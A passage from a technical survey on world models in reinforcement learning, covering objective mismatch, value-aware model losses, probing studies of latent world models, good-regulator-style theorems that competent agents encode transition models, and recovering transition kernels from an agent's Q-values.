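Every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but the activity in the channels that represent its planned paths doesn't record how long a path is. The agent still tends to choose short paths, as it would if it compared their lengths, but it does so because the network extends all candidates at the same rate and a shorter one connects box and target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

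Sokoban is a poor test of whether an agent drops information irrelevant to its reward, because the agent sees the whole board and almost any wall or box can determine whether a level is solvable. The network's design also favours a local rule, since it applies the same weights to every square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

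## What does a faithful model buy, and what does it cost?

MuZero plays well with a model that mispredicts much of what could happen, so it isn't obvious that a more accurate model would raise scores. Designers can still choose between value-directed training, which penalises errors in reward and value, and prediction training, which penalises errors about the next state or observation even when they don't affect reward. Many agents combine the two, and a network of limited size then has to divide its capacity between them.

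### Better predictions without better control

In Grimm and colleagues' experiments, small models led to better plans when they learned from values than when they learned by maximum likelihood. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises likelihood, but the planner uses the resulting model to maximise reward, and a high likelihood doesn't guarantee a high reward.

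Researchers collected 1,000 models of Cart-pole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and compared the likelihood each model gave to data with the reward a planner earned by using it. On data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more. On data spread over the whole state space, there was no clear trend. The researchers then took a Cart-pole model that earned 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The altered model earned 98, and its likelihood was slightly higher than before. This shows that a model can look accurate and still be bad for control, but ordinary training doesn't search for such models, so it might seldom produce one.

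As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave training examples less weight the farther they were from the best trajectory. The planner then needed less data to do well. But the method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and models trained only on points very close to it did worse, even on a single task, because the planner strayed into states missing from their training data.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, find that research on video-generating world models has run into objective mismatch again by judging models on image quality. They also point out that planners favor whatever the model overrates, so reducing its average error may not prevent bad choices. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) takes the value-directed approach to its limit with a model for machine-learning engineering agents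 that predicts only the reward an action will bring.

### The Push-T test

A planner can also choose badly because it misjudges outcomes that the model predicted correctly. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated these errors from prediction errors in JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, models that learn to predict the codes of future images without using reward. The planner chooses a sequence of actions by measuring how far the predicted code is from the code of a goal image.

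In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The researchers wrote sets of 32 action sequences, ran them all in the simulator, and checked whether the one JEPA-WM ranked highest was the best. JEPA-WM picked the best sequence in 2.4% of the sets, compared with 5.8% for a random choice. When they scored the image each sequence actually led to, instead of the predicted one, the figure rose to 20.7%. So prediction errors explain some of the planner's wrong choices, but even with perfect predictions it would have chosen wrongly in almost four sets out of five.

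The main experiment used sequences from the planner's own search. The table gives JEPA-WM's regret, scaled so that always choosing the best sequence scores 0 and choosing at random scores 1.

| Task | Scoring the predicted outcome | Scoring the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze: roll a ball through a maze | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall: reach the next room through a door | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 |
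| MetaWorld: move a robot arm past a wall | 0.94 | 0.83 |

In PointMaze, a more accurate model would remove nearly all the regret. In Push-T it would hardly help, because the distance between codes poorly predicts which of these sequences is better. Planning can succeed even when the agent chooses poorly among candidates. With a wide search and frequent replanning, the PointMaze agent reached its goal in 91% of episodes, although the sequence it ranked first at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than one picked at random from the final candidates.

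*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on Push-T. Linear probes read the state from four models with R² between 0.89 and 0.90, but the agents' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. Prediction helped more in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), where text-game agents used a learned value function to judge outcomes. Agents scored 66.4% when they chose by predicted outcomes, which was not far below the 70.4% they scored with true outcomes and 9.5 points above a majority vote.

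### Where value losses go wrong

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that value-directed training of stochastic models, including training with MuZero's loss, can fail even at predicting value.

Suppose "left" leads to room A with probability 0.7 and to room B otherwise, and that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The loss draws a room from the model, compares its value with that of the room the agent really reached, and squares the difference. If the model gives A probability q, the average penalty is

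$$0.3\,q + 0.7\,(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.4\,q.$$

The true model, with q = 0.7, gets a penalty of 0.42. A model that always predicts A gets only 0.3, so training favours it, although it puts the expected value of the next room at 1 instead of 0.7. In general, the loss also penalises variation in the model's own predictions. Voelcker and colleagues' correction estimates that variation from several draws and subtracts it. Here the variance is q(1−q), so the corrected penalty is 0.7 − 1.4q + q², which is lowest at the true value of 0.7.

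MuZero's model is deterministic, so its predictions have no variance to penalise. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some deterministic model gives the right expected value even in a random environment. But to get the value right in this example, such a model would have to predict a state worth 0.7, which never occurs because neither room has that value.

MuZero's loss can also bias the value function in random environments, even if the model is correct, as *λ-models* (2023) had already pointed out. A correct model will sometimes sample room A when the agent has reached B, and the loss then pushes the value of A towards 0. An agent that learned values only from this loss would value both rooms at 0.7. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and learning the value function separately.

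In small, randomly generated problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where transitions were nearly deterministic. It clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoids but made less difference on simulated dogs.

### What reconstruction and self-prediction add

Early in training, an agent that has rarely received a reward has poor value estimates, so its model can learn little from them. Prediction losses provide a target at every step. They can also raise the supervision rank, the number of independent things the model has to predict.

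Agents in the Dreamer line get this target from reconstructing images. EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 get it from the consistency term described earlier, also called latent self-prediction:

$$\big\| \hat f(\varphi(x), a) - \varphi(x') \big\|^2.$$

Here φ is the encoder, f̂ the model, x the current observation, a the action and x' the next observation. This loss alone has a useless solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every observation the same code and the model predicts that code perfectly. Losses on reward and value prevent collapse, but they force the encoder to separate only states that differ in reward or value. In the original two-room building, where both rooms are worth 1, an encoder could still give A and B the same code. Reconstruction would penalise that if the rooms looked different, but not if they differed only in something the camera couldn't see.

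Self-prediction can also conflict with the value loss. If the next room is random, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the possible codes. The value of that average equals the average value of the rooms only if the value function is a linear function of the code plus a constant. Even so, Voelcker and colleagues found that their agents needed self-prediction to perform more than trivially on the humanoid tasks.

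*GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, also supports training on a richer signal. A version that predicted only value did so less accurately than one that also predicted future states. But the benefits of prediction training may not all come from better predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained language agents to predict the next observation, sometimes giving them mismatched targets. The mismatched targets reduced prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6%, yet the agents still did substantially better on their tasks than the original model. The trained agents considered more actions and repeated themselves less, which might explain some of the improvement.

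Neither kind of extra loss guarantees a faithful model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which is trained by self-prediction without reward and avoids collapse through a loss term that keeps its codes spread out. They ran each model forward and measured how well its predicted codes matched the codes of the real observations, where 100% is a perfect match. They also used probes to check that the codes contained the physical state, because a collapsed model could score 100% without it.

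On Cart-pole, with single images and the true velocities as input, LeWM scored 94.4% after 30 steps but earned a reward of only 195. TD-MPC2 scored 5.0% but earned 865, so a high reward wasn't evidence of an accurate model. TD-MPC2's learned policy and value function may compensate for a bad model. LeWM depends on planning with its model, and swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over 30 steps wasn't enough for a high reward.

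Without the extra velocity input, the image-based models recorded positions much better than velocities. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so a code can reproduce the image without containing the speed. Missing information was only part of the problem, because even when LeWM received the full state in a scrambled but reversible form, it solved the task only with the mildest scrambling.

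### Small objects in large pictures

The errors that add most to a prediction loss needn't be the ones that matter for the task or for a person's questions. Suppose an image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, and a ball covers four of them. If leaving out the ball causes an error of 1 in each of its pixels, the average squared error over the image is 4/4,096, or about 0.001. Getting the brightness of every pixel wrong by 0.05 gives an average of 0.0025. A model with little spare capacity would therefore reduce its loss more by correcting the background than by including the ball. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tried to counter this by adding a penalty for the worst pixel in each image.

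*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) measured what two models trained to predict record about Atari games. IRIS compresses each image into 16 symbols and predicts the symbols that follow. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. The table gives the best R² that linear probes achieved on Breakout.

| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
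|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle and score are poor tests of what the models learned, because a probe can read them from the raw image. The ball is a better test. Both models made its position much easier to read, but the probes still recovered it far from perfectly. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, the linear probes scored 0.97 and 0.98 on the ball. These higher scores are consistent with crowding out, but the games differ in other ways too.

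Zhang also shifted IRIS's internal activity along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed its predictions more, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses this information. But larger shifts in many other directions might do the same, and the study includes no comparison with random directions. All the variables tested matter for playing the game, so the results don't show whether prediction training preserves information that doesn't affect reward.

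### When the reward changes

A faithful model can be reused. Suppose the designers of the original building change the reward so that leaving room B earns nothing, and tell the agent. With the true layout, the agent can recalculate its plan and go left to A without any new experience. With the swapped layout, it goes right, expecting A, and ends up in B with no reward, which is worse than it would do on average by choosing at random. The same error would mislead a person who used the agent's model to avoid waking somebody in room B.

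*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) generalises the argument for reuse. It uses the model's prediction error to bound how much return an agent can lose by planning with the model, and the bound doesn't depend on the reward function. An agent can therefore plan for any reward with little loss of return if its model has low error everywhere and the model's codes retain enough information. A model with large errors may still be good enough for a particular reward.

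Anand and colleagues compared MuZero trained with its usual loss to MuZero trained with added reconstruction, self-prediction or contrastive losses. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, the agents trained on 500 levels per game and then played new ones. The added losses improved their scores, but the new levels mostly kept the same reward rule. The researchers tested new rewards on Meta-World, where a robot arm learns 45 tasks and then faces different ones, and the added losses helped less there.

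This result is weaker than one would expect from the argument for reuse, but it doesn't refute that argument. The researchers measured the agents' success, which depends on the policy and value function as well as the model, and prediction losses don't guarantee a faithful model. A new reward can also require actions that the agent rarely took before, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's model is less accurate for such actions.

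## When does competence at many goals force an accurate model?

An agent with an accurate model can plan for rewards it has never encountered. Several theorems address the converse, that an agent must contain accurate information about its environment if it does well at enough different goals. The oldest concerns a single goal and proves much less than the title of its paper suggests.

### The good regulator

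Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, consider a system whose state varies and a regulator that responds to it. The state and the response together determine an outcome. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating in a cold room and the cooling in a hot one produces a comfortable temperature either way. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if it minimises the entropy of the outcome,

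$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is 0 when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the minimum outcome entropy always gives the same response to the same state. Suppose an optimal regulator mixed two responses in some state, and these led to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome was already more common would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so reduce its entropy, which means the regulator could not have been optimal. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. They accept that other optimal regulators may not be models, but consider those needlessly complex.

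Such a rule is just a deterministic policy, and Richens and colleagues point out that it may even assign the same action to every state. In the two-room building, "always go left" brings the agent to the exit every time, so the entropy of the final outcome is 0, but the policy contains no information about which room is on the left. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) adds that the proof only shows that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it. The real regulator may not do this internally.

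Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. A commenter in the online discussion of *Fixing the good regulator theorem* imagines streets that fill with rubbish unless someone intervenes, which works only sometimes. A regulator that does nothing gets the most predictable outcome and so counts as good. Others replied that "regulator" here means something that keeps outcomes regular, and that one can restate pursuing utility as reducing entropy. But johnswentworth conceded that the original proof doesn't work for the restated problem.

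The claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates has survived in weaker and stronger forms. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem concerns how an observer can interpret an agent that succeeds at regulation, more than the agent's machinery.

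johnswentworth proposes a repair that adds more tasks. The regulator sees some data, stores a summary, and only later learns which task it faces. If every change in what the data imply about the system would change the best strategy for at least one possible task, the summary must preserve everything the data reveal about the system. If the regulator knew in advance that it faced a single task, it could store just the answer for that task.

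### Competence at sequences of goals

Richens and colleagues also rely on variety, but they obtain a transition kernel and a bound on its error. Their environments have a fixed kernel and finitely many states, and the agent fully observes the current state. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, though perhaps only after many attempts.

The agent receives a goal instead of a reward function. The goal might be to reach a certain state or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of sub-goals in it. They can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

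The theorem assumes that the agent is competent but assumes nothing about its training or design. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 50% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

An observer who can see what such an agent does for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

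$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.022 at a depth of 1,001. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal one, yet the bound at a depth of 1,001 is still 0.065. Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks faster for agents close to optimal, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

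An agent's model can still be wrong about rare transitions. If an action leads to some outcome once in ten thousand attempts, an agent competent only at shallow goals can treat that outcome as impossible. The absolute error in the probability is only 0.0001, but the relative error is 100%. This matters if the rare outcome is the one a person is worried about.

### How a choice reveals a probability

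Suppose "left" from S in the two-room building leads to room A with probability 0.7 and otherwise to room B, and either action at the exit returns the agent to S. At the exit, the agent receives a goal it can meet in two ways. It can go left at once and then reach A at most k times in ten tries of "left" from S, or it can go right at once and then reach A more than k times in ten such tries. The first move only shows which alternative the agent has chosen.

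After that move, the best chance of success no longer depends on skill. The agent only has to keep returning to S and going left, and it has unlimited time. The number of arrivals in A has the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

When k is 6, the chance of "at most 6" is 0.35 and the chance of "more than 6" is 0.65, so an optimal agent goes right. When k is 7, the chance of "at most 7" is 0.62, so the agent goes left. An observer who raises k from 0 sees the agent switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/10. Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. With a hundred tries instead of ten, the range would be only about 0.01 wide, which is why deeper goals allow a more precise estimate. Each try adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21.

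An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.5, the agent can choose an alternative that is half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. It could not switch at 5, because "at most 5" has a chance of only 0.15. Repeating the procedure for each state, action and next state gives the whole kernel.

An agent with the swapped layout could not pass this test. It collects the full return in the original deterministic building, but if its goal is to be in room A after leaving S, it goes right and arrives in B. The bound is 0 for deterministic transitions, so any agent with δ below 1 must model them exactly.

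### Immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues show that no other proof could give one. They consider an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after the next action". Its choices show which action is best for each set of states, but they are compatible with any value of any single transition probability. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were.

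An observer can still learn something from such an agent's choices. If it goes left whenever its goal is to be in A next, then "left" must be at least as likely as "right" to lead there, which rules out the swapped layout. But the observer can't infer the actual probabilities from immediate goals, because the agent never has to weigh one uncertain outcome against a different one several steps away.

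### Recovering a model from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The researchers used a simplified algorithm to estimate the kernel from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error in the estimated probabilities.

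| Greatest goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The estimates were still good when the agents did well on average. This is encouraging because real agents also tend to fail completely at a few goals.

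But these agents were model-based, meaning that each had learned an explicit kernel from its experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model that is known to exist, but not that a model-free agent would acquire one. Beyond a depth of 50, deeper goals hardly reduced the error, while more experience reduced it a lot, as one would expect if the algorithm was recovering the agents' own models, including their mistakes.

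Richens and colleagues make that possibility precise. Their algorithm returns an accurate model of the environment, within a bound, if the agent succeeds in reality. If the agent is instead competent by the standards of its own model, the algorithm returns that model, with the same bound. For an agent that plans consistently with the swapped layout, it would return the swapped layout.

### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

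The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers only deterministic agents in environments they can fully observe. Santiago Cifuentes removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

If agents can randomise, δ must be below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, whatever the probabilities were, and an observer could learn nothing about them from its choices. Below that limit, the agent must favour the likelier alternative whenever the gap is large enough, and the observer looks for the point where its preference switches. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, though the bound is looser.

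Cifuentes also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough, such as reaching A several times in a row or missing it several times in a row. The original proof uses goals with a separate alternative for every possible order of successes and failures, so the number of alternatives grows rapidly with depth. To see why two can be enough, suppose the probability of reaching A is 0.7. Three arrivals in a row then have a chance of 0.343 and a single miss has a chance of 0.3, so an optimal agent chooses the three arrivals. Four arrivals in a row have a chance of only 0.24, so the agent chooses the miss instead. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

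The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can act at random and will eventually try the relevant action in the relevant state as often as necessary. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. The agent needs to know only which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes suggests that the result could fail if slow success counted for less.

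If the goals were about observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the transition kernel. It is an open question which transitions such goals would reveal in less extreme cases.

### Agents that cope with changed environments

Competence can also mean coping when the environment changes and the goal stays the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that face one decision, such as whether to treat a patient. It describes the environment as a causal model, which consists of a graph of which variables influence which others and the probabilities involved. A change is an intervention on a variable, such as fixing its value or shifting it by some amount. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise in the new conditions.

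Their proof also works by finding the point where a decision switches. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients without examining them, and treating a healthy person is as bad as failing to treat a sick one. In one ward, everyone was exposed to an infection, and a fraction q are sick. In another, an earlier drug has cured everyone. If a share m of the patients comes from the cured ward, the proportion who are sick is (1 − m)q, and the best decision switches from treating to not treating when this falls below one half. A doctor who switches at m = 0.375 has revealed that q is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

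If an agent decides optimally under every mixture of such interventions, an observer can recover the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors grow in proportion to its loss, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, except finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

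This theorem doesn't cover most reinforcement learning, because it assumes the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption. Where the theorem applies, it implies that the agent has learned more than a transition kernel. Suppose a lamp and a warning light always come on together. A kernel can predict both perfectly without specifying whether the lamp's circuit drives the light, but an agent that must cope with somebody cutting the lamp's wire has to know whether it does.

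### What competence leaves undetermined

The theorems require an agent's model to be accurate only about what its goals depend on. If all the goals concern the agent's location, the model can be entirely wrong about the lamp that flickers at random in the building. If the goals mention only "a room", A and B remain interchangeable. A variable that no goal mentions still matters if it affects one that a goal mentions. For example, if the agent were more likely to miss the left-hand door in the dark, goals about rooms would require some knowledge of the lamp. Richens and Everitt's result has the same limit, since it recovers only variables upstream of utility. Similarly, in the theory of value equivalence, each added function constrains the model only in the directions it tests.

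One can object that the theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes most of what it proves. Choosing between reaching A at most seven times and reaching it more than seven times is almost a direct question about the probability of reaching A, so an agent that chooses correctly for every transition must have information about every transition. Richens and colleagues can reply that sequences and alternatives are a normal part of following instructions, and that the proof uses only a small set of them for each transition. The simpler goals in Cifuentes's proof strengthen this reply. But even the small environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the instructions people actually give may never involve most of them.

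Another objection is that an agent could count as containing a model even if nothing in it predicts anything. It could be just a table, like a chess endgame database, that lists the right first move for each goal in the proof. An observer could still reconstruct the kernel from the table. Richens and colleagues accept that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it encodes. A table becomes impractically large if the agent must handle every goal up to a large depth, since even the number of goals with two alternatives grows exponentially with depth, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

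The reverse error is also possible. An agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and anyone judging by its choices would then underestimate what it knows.

These results are consistent with the measurements showing that MuZero's models are inaccurate. MuZero learns each game with one reward, so it doesn't meet the theorems' assumption of competence at many goals. The theorems also don't imply that training on many goals will succeed. Richens and Everitt warn that if the training data are compatible with several causal models, the agent can't learn the right one and so can't be robust.

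### Does evolution favour true perceptions?

Perception researchers have had a parallel dispute, with evolutionary fitness in place of reward. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) compares two strategies for choosing between options based on what an organism perceives. The "truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of the world behind each perception and picks the option whose estimated state has the highest fitness. The "fitness-only" strategy picks the option whose perception has the highest expected fitness, without estimating the state.

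Suppose one perception comes from a state worth 5 with probability 0.6 and from a worthless one otherwise, while another always comes from a state worth 4. The truth strategy compares 5 with 4 and picks the first option. The fitness-only strategy compares 3 with 4 and picks the second, which is better on average. Prakash and colleagues prove that, across all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the fitness-only strategy strictly beats the truth strategy with a probability of at least

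$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1},$$

where |X| is the number of different perceptions the organism can have. This is 0.78 for ten perceptions and 0.98 for a hundred.

The truth strategy loses here because it keeps only its best guess and discards the probabilities. An organism that kept the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would also calculate an expected fitness of 3 and choose correctly. The theorem therefore counts against acting on a single best guess, not against using accurate probabilities. It also supports the weaker point that an organism with one fixed measure of fitness doesn't need to represent states at all.

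Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) question the assumption of a single measure of utility in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. A person may view a stick as firewood on one occasion and as a weapon on another, but it looks the same both times. A perceptual system that stays the same across purposes has to preserve the information each purpose requires. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, the difference between perceptions tuned to utility and perceptions that matched the world disappeared as the number of independent utility functions increased.

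Their argument depends on perception being inflexible. If perception could change completely with each purpose, an organism could use a different distorted picture for each one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't require this inflexibility. An agent could use a separate network for every goal, and the networks' choices together would still determine the transition kernel, even if no single network contained it.

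## Can an agent's picture of the world be recovered from its values?

Richens and colleagues recover a transition kernel from an agent's choices between long sequences of goals. An observer can learn more from Q-values than from choices, because each Q-value is a number that depends on where an action leads. Q-learning looks for Q-values that satisfy the Bellman equation in a given environment. Letcher and colleagues reverse this with P-learning, which takes the agent's Q-values as given and looks for a transition kernel that satisfies the equation. The observer has to know the agent's Q-values, policy, rewards and discount, but doesn't have to see any transitions.

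The method is meant for goal-conditioned agents, which train on many reward functions and receive an input indicating which one applies. It can succeed only if the kernel is identifiable, meaning that the available information is compatible with just one kernel.

### One equation for each goal

Suppose that the reward depends on the goal g and on the state s' that the agent enters. Entering s' is then worth

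$$M(s',g) = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g),$$

which is the reward on arrival plus the discounted value of being there. The Q-value of an action is the average of these numbers over the possible next states,

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, M(s',g).$$

The observer knows everything here except the probabilities. Each goal gives one equation, and the probabilities are the same in all of them because the environment doesn't change with the goal. Together the equations form a linear system,

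$$M\,P(s,a) = Q(s,a),$$

where M is a table with a row for each goal and a column for each state. P(s,a) lists the probabilities of the next states, and Q(s,a) lists the action's Q-values, one per goal. Each pair of state and action has its own system, but M is the same for all of them.

In the two-room building, the only goal is to reach the exit, and γ is 0.9. Entering S is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, entering either room is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and entering the exit is worth 1. "Left" from S has a Q-value of 0.9, so

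$$0.81\,p_S + 0.9\,p_A + 0.9\,p_B + p_G = 0.9.$$

The true layout (p_A = 1), the swapped layout (p_B = 1) and any mixture of the two all solve this equation. In another solution, "left" leads back to S with probability 10/19 and straight to the exit with probability 9/19. Fixing each action's expected reward ruled out that model in the earlier discussion of value equivalence. Here the reward depends on the next state, so an error in the predicted reward can offset an error in the predicted value.

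### P-learning and its starting guess

P-learning begins with a guess P₀ at the probabilities and improves it step by step. When the states are few enough to list in a table, the update is

$$P_{n+1} = P_n - \alpha\, M^\top (M P_n - Q),$$

where α is a small step size. The bracket contains the gap between the Q-values that the current guess implies and the agent's actual ones. Multiplying by M^⊤ turns the gap into a correction for each next state. If the guess implies too high a Q-value, the update lowers the probabilities, and lowers them most for the next states that are worth most.

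Letcher and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, the process converges to

$$P_\infty = M^{+} Q + (I - M^{+} M)\,P_0,$$

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a substitute for an inverse that exists for any table, and I is the identity matrix. The first term contains what the Q-values determine. The second contains whatever part of the starting guess has no effect on them. If M has full rank, meaning that none of its columns is a weighted sum of the others, the second term is zero and the starting guess doesn't matter.

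With a single goal in the building, P-learning's answer depends heavily on the observer's starting guess. If the observer starts by giving each of the four states a probability of 0.25, the implied Q-value for "left" is 0.9025. This is almost right, so P-learning hardly changes the probabilities, which end between 0.2492 and 0.2494. If the observer starts from the swapped layout instead, the implied Q-value is exactly right, and P-learning returns the swapped layout unchanged.

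The four probabilities in the first case add up to 0.997 because the plain update doesn't force them to sum to 1. They can also become negative. A variant of the method corrects both problems by moving to the nearest valid set of probabilities after each step.

### Telling the rooms apart

Suppose the designers add a reward of 0.01 for entering room A. Entering A is now worth 0.91 and entering B is still worth 0.9. If the observer knows the building is deterministic, P-learning reduces to finding the state whose column in M matches the action's Q-values. "Left" has a Q-value of 0.91, which matches only A.

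Without the assumption that the building is deterministic, "left" could instead lead to B with probability 0.9 and to the exit with probability 0.1, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 is also 0.91.

Detecting such a small difference also requires very accurate Q-values. Suppose the agent has learned 0.905 for both "left" and "right". The correct values are 0.91 and 0.9 in the true layout, and 0.9 and 0.91 in the swapped one, so each estimate is off by 0.005 in either case. No method could determine from these numbers which layout is real. In general, if Δ is the smallest distance between two columns of M, errors of Δ/2 are enough to make every method fail in the worst case.

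Matching is certain to succeed if the errors stay below

$$\frac{\Delta}{2(1+\gamma m)},$$

where m is the number of actions. (The theorem as printed multiplies by 1 + γm, which would contradict the limit of Δ/2, but the proof divides by it.) If the agent follows the same policy for every goal, as it must when there is only one, the factor m drops out. In the building, that makes errors below about 0.0026 safe.

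A second goal works much better than a small bonus. This goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching room A and 0 for anything else. Each column of M then contains two numbers.

| Goal | Entering S | Entering A | Entering B | Entering the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Reach room A | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Left" has Q-values of 0.9 and 1, which match A, and "right" has 0.9 and 0, which match B. The columns for A and B are now 1 apart instead of 0.01. The second goal singles out the true layout, as the function w did in the discussion of value equivalence.

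### How many rewards are enough?

Letcher and colleagues prove general versions of these results for worlds with finitely many states. The table shows how many reward functions are enough to identify the kernel from exact Q-values.

| Kind of world | Rewards that suffice |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| At most N next states per action, and the observer knows which | N − 1 |
| At most N next states per action, and the observer doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
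| Any stochastic world | As many as there are states |

These numbers hold for generic rewards: if the reward for each state were picked at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exception would be zero. But designers don't pick rewards at random. The reward in the building is 0 everywhere except at the exit, so the rooms tie. Adding random noise to the reward breaks such ties, as the 0.01 for room A does, though small noise may leave gaps too small to distinguish from errors in the Q-values.

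In stochastic worlds, a common choice is to set one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. This works for almost every policy and discount. Letcher and colleagues give a three-state exception in which M loses full rank only when the discount is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the same policy is used for all the goals, and the Q-value errors for each action add up to at most ε over those goals, then the errors in that action's transition probabilities add up to at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.04 when ε is 0.01.

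The numbers of goals in the table are always enough, but sometimes fewer will do. In the four-state building, two goals are enough even for an observer who doesn't assume that the building is deterministic. For "left", the second goal requires 0.9p_S + p_A = 1, which valid probabilities can satisfy only if p_A is 1.

In some stochastic worlds with four or more states, values for a single reward function don't determine the transition probabilities, even if an observer collects values for many policies or varies the discount. Suppose an action leads from a starting state to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave. The rooms give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at every step, and the action leads to them with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average reward is 1 per step, the same as if the action always led to the middle room. The agent's choices inside the rooms make no difference,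 so changing the policy doesn't help. A different discount multiplies the value of every room by the same factor, so the averages still agree. For any rewards in the three rooms, some other set of probabilities gives the same average. A second reward function, with a reward only in the middle room, would distinguish the two possibilities in this example.

### Working from a single value function

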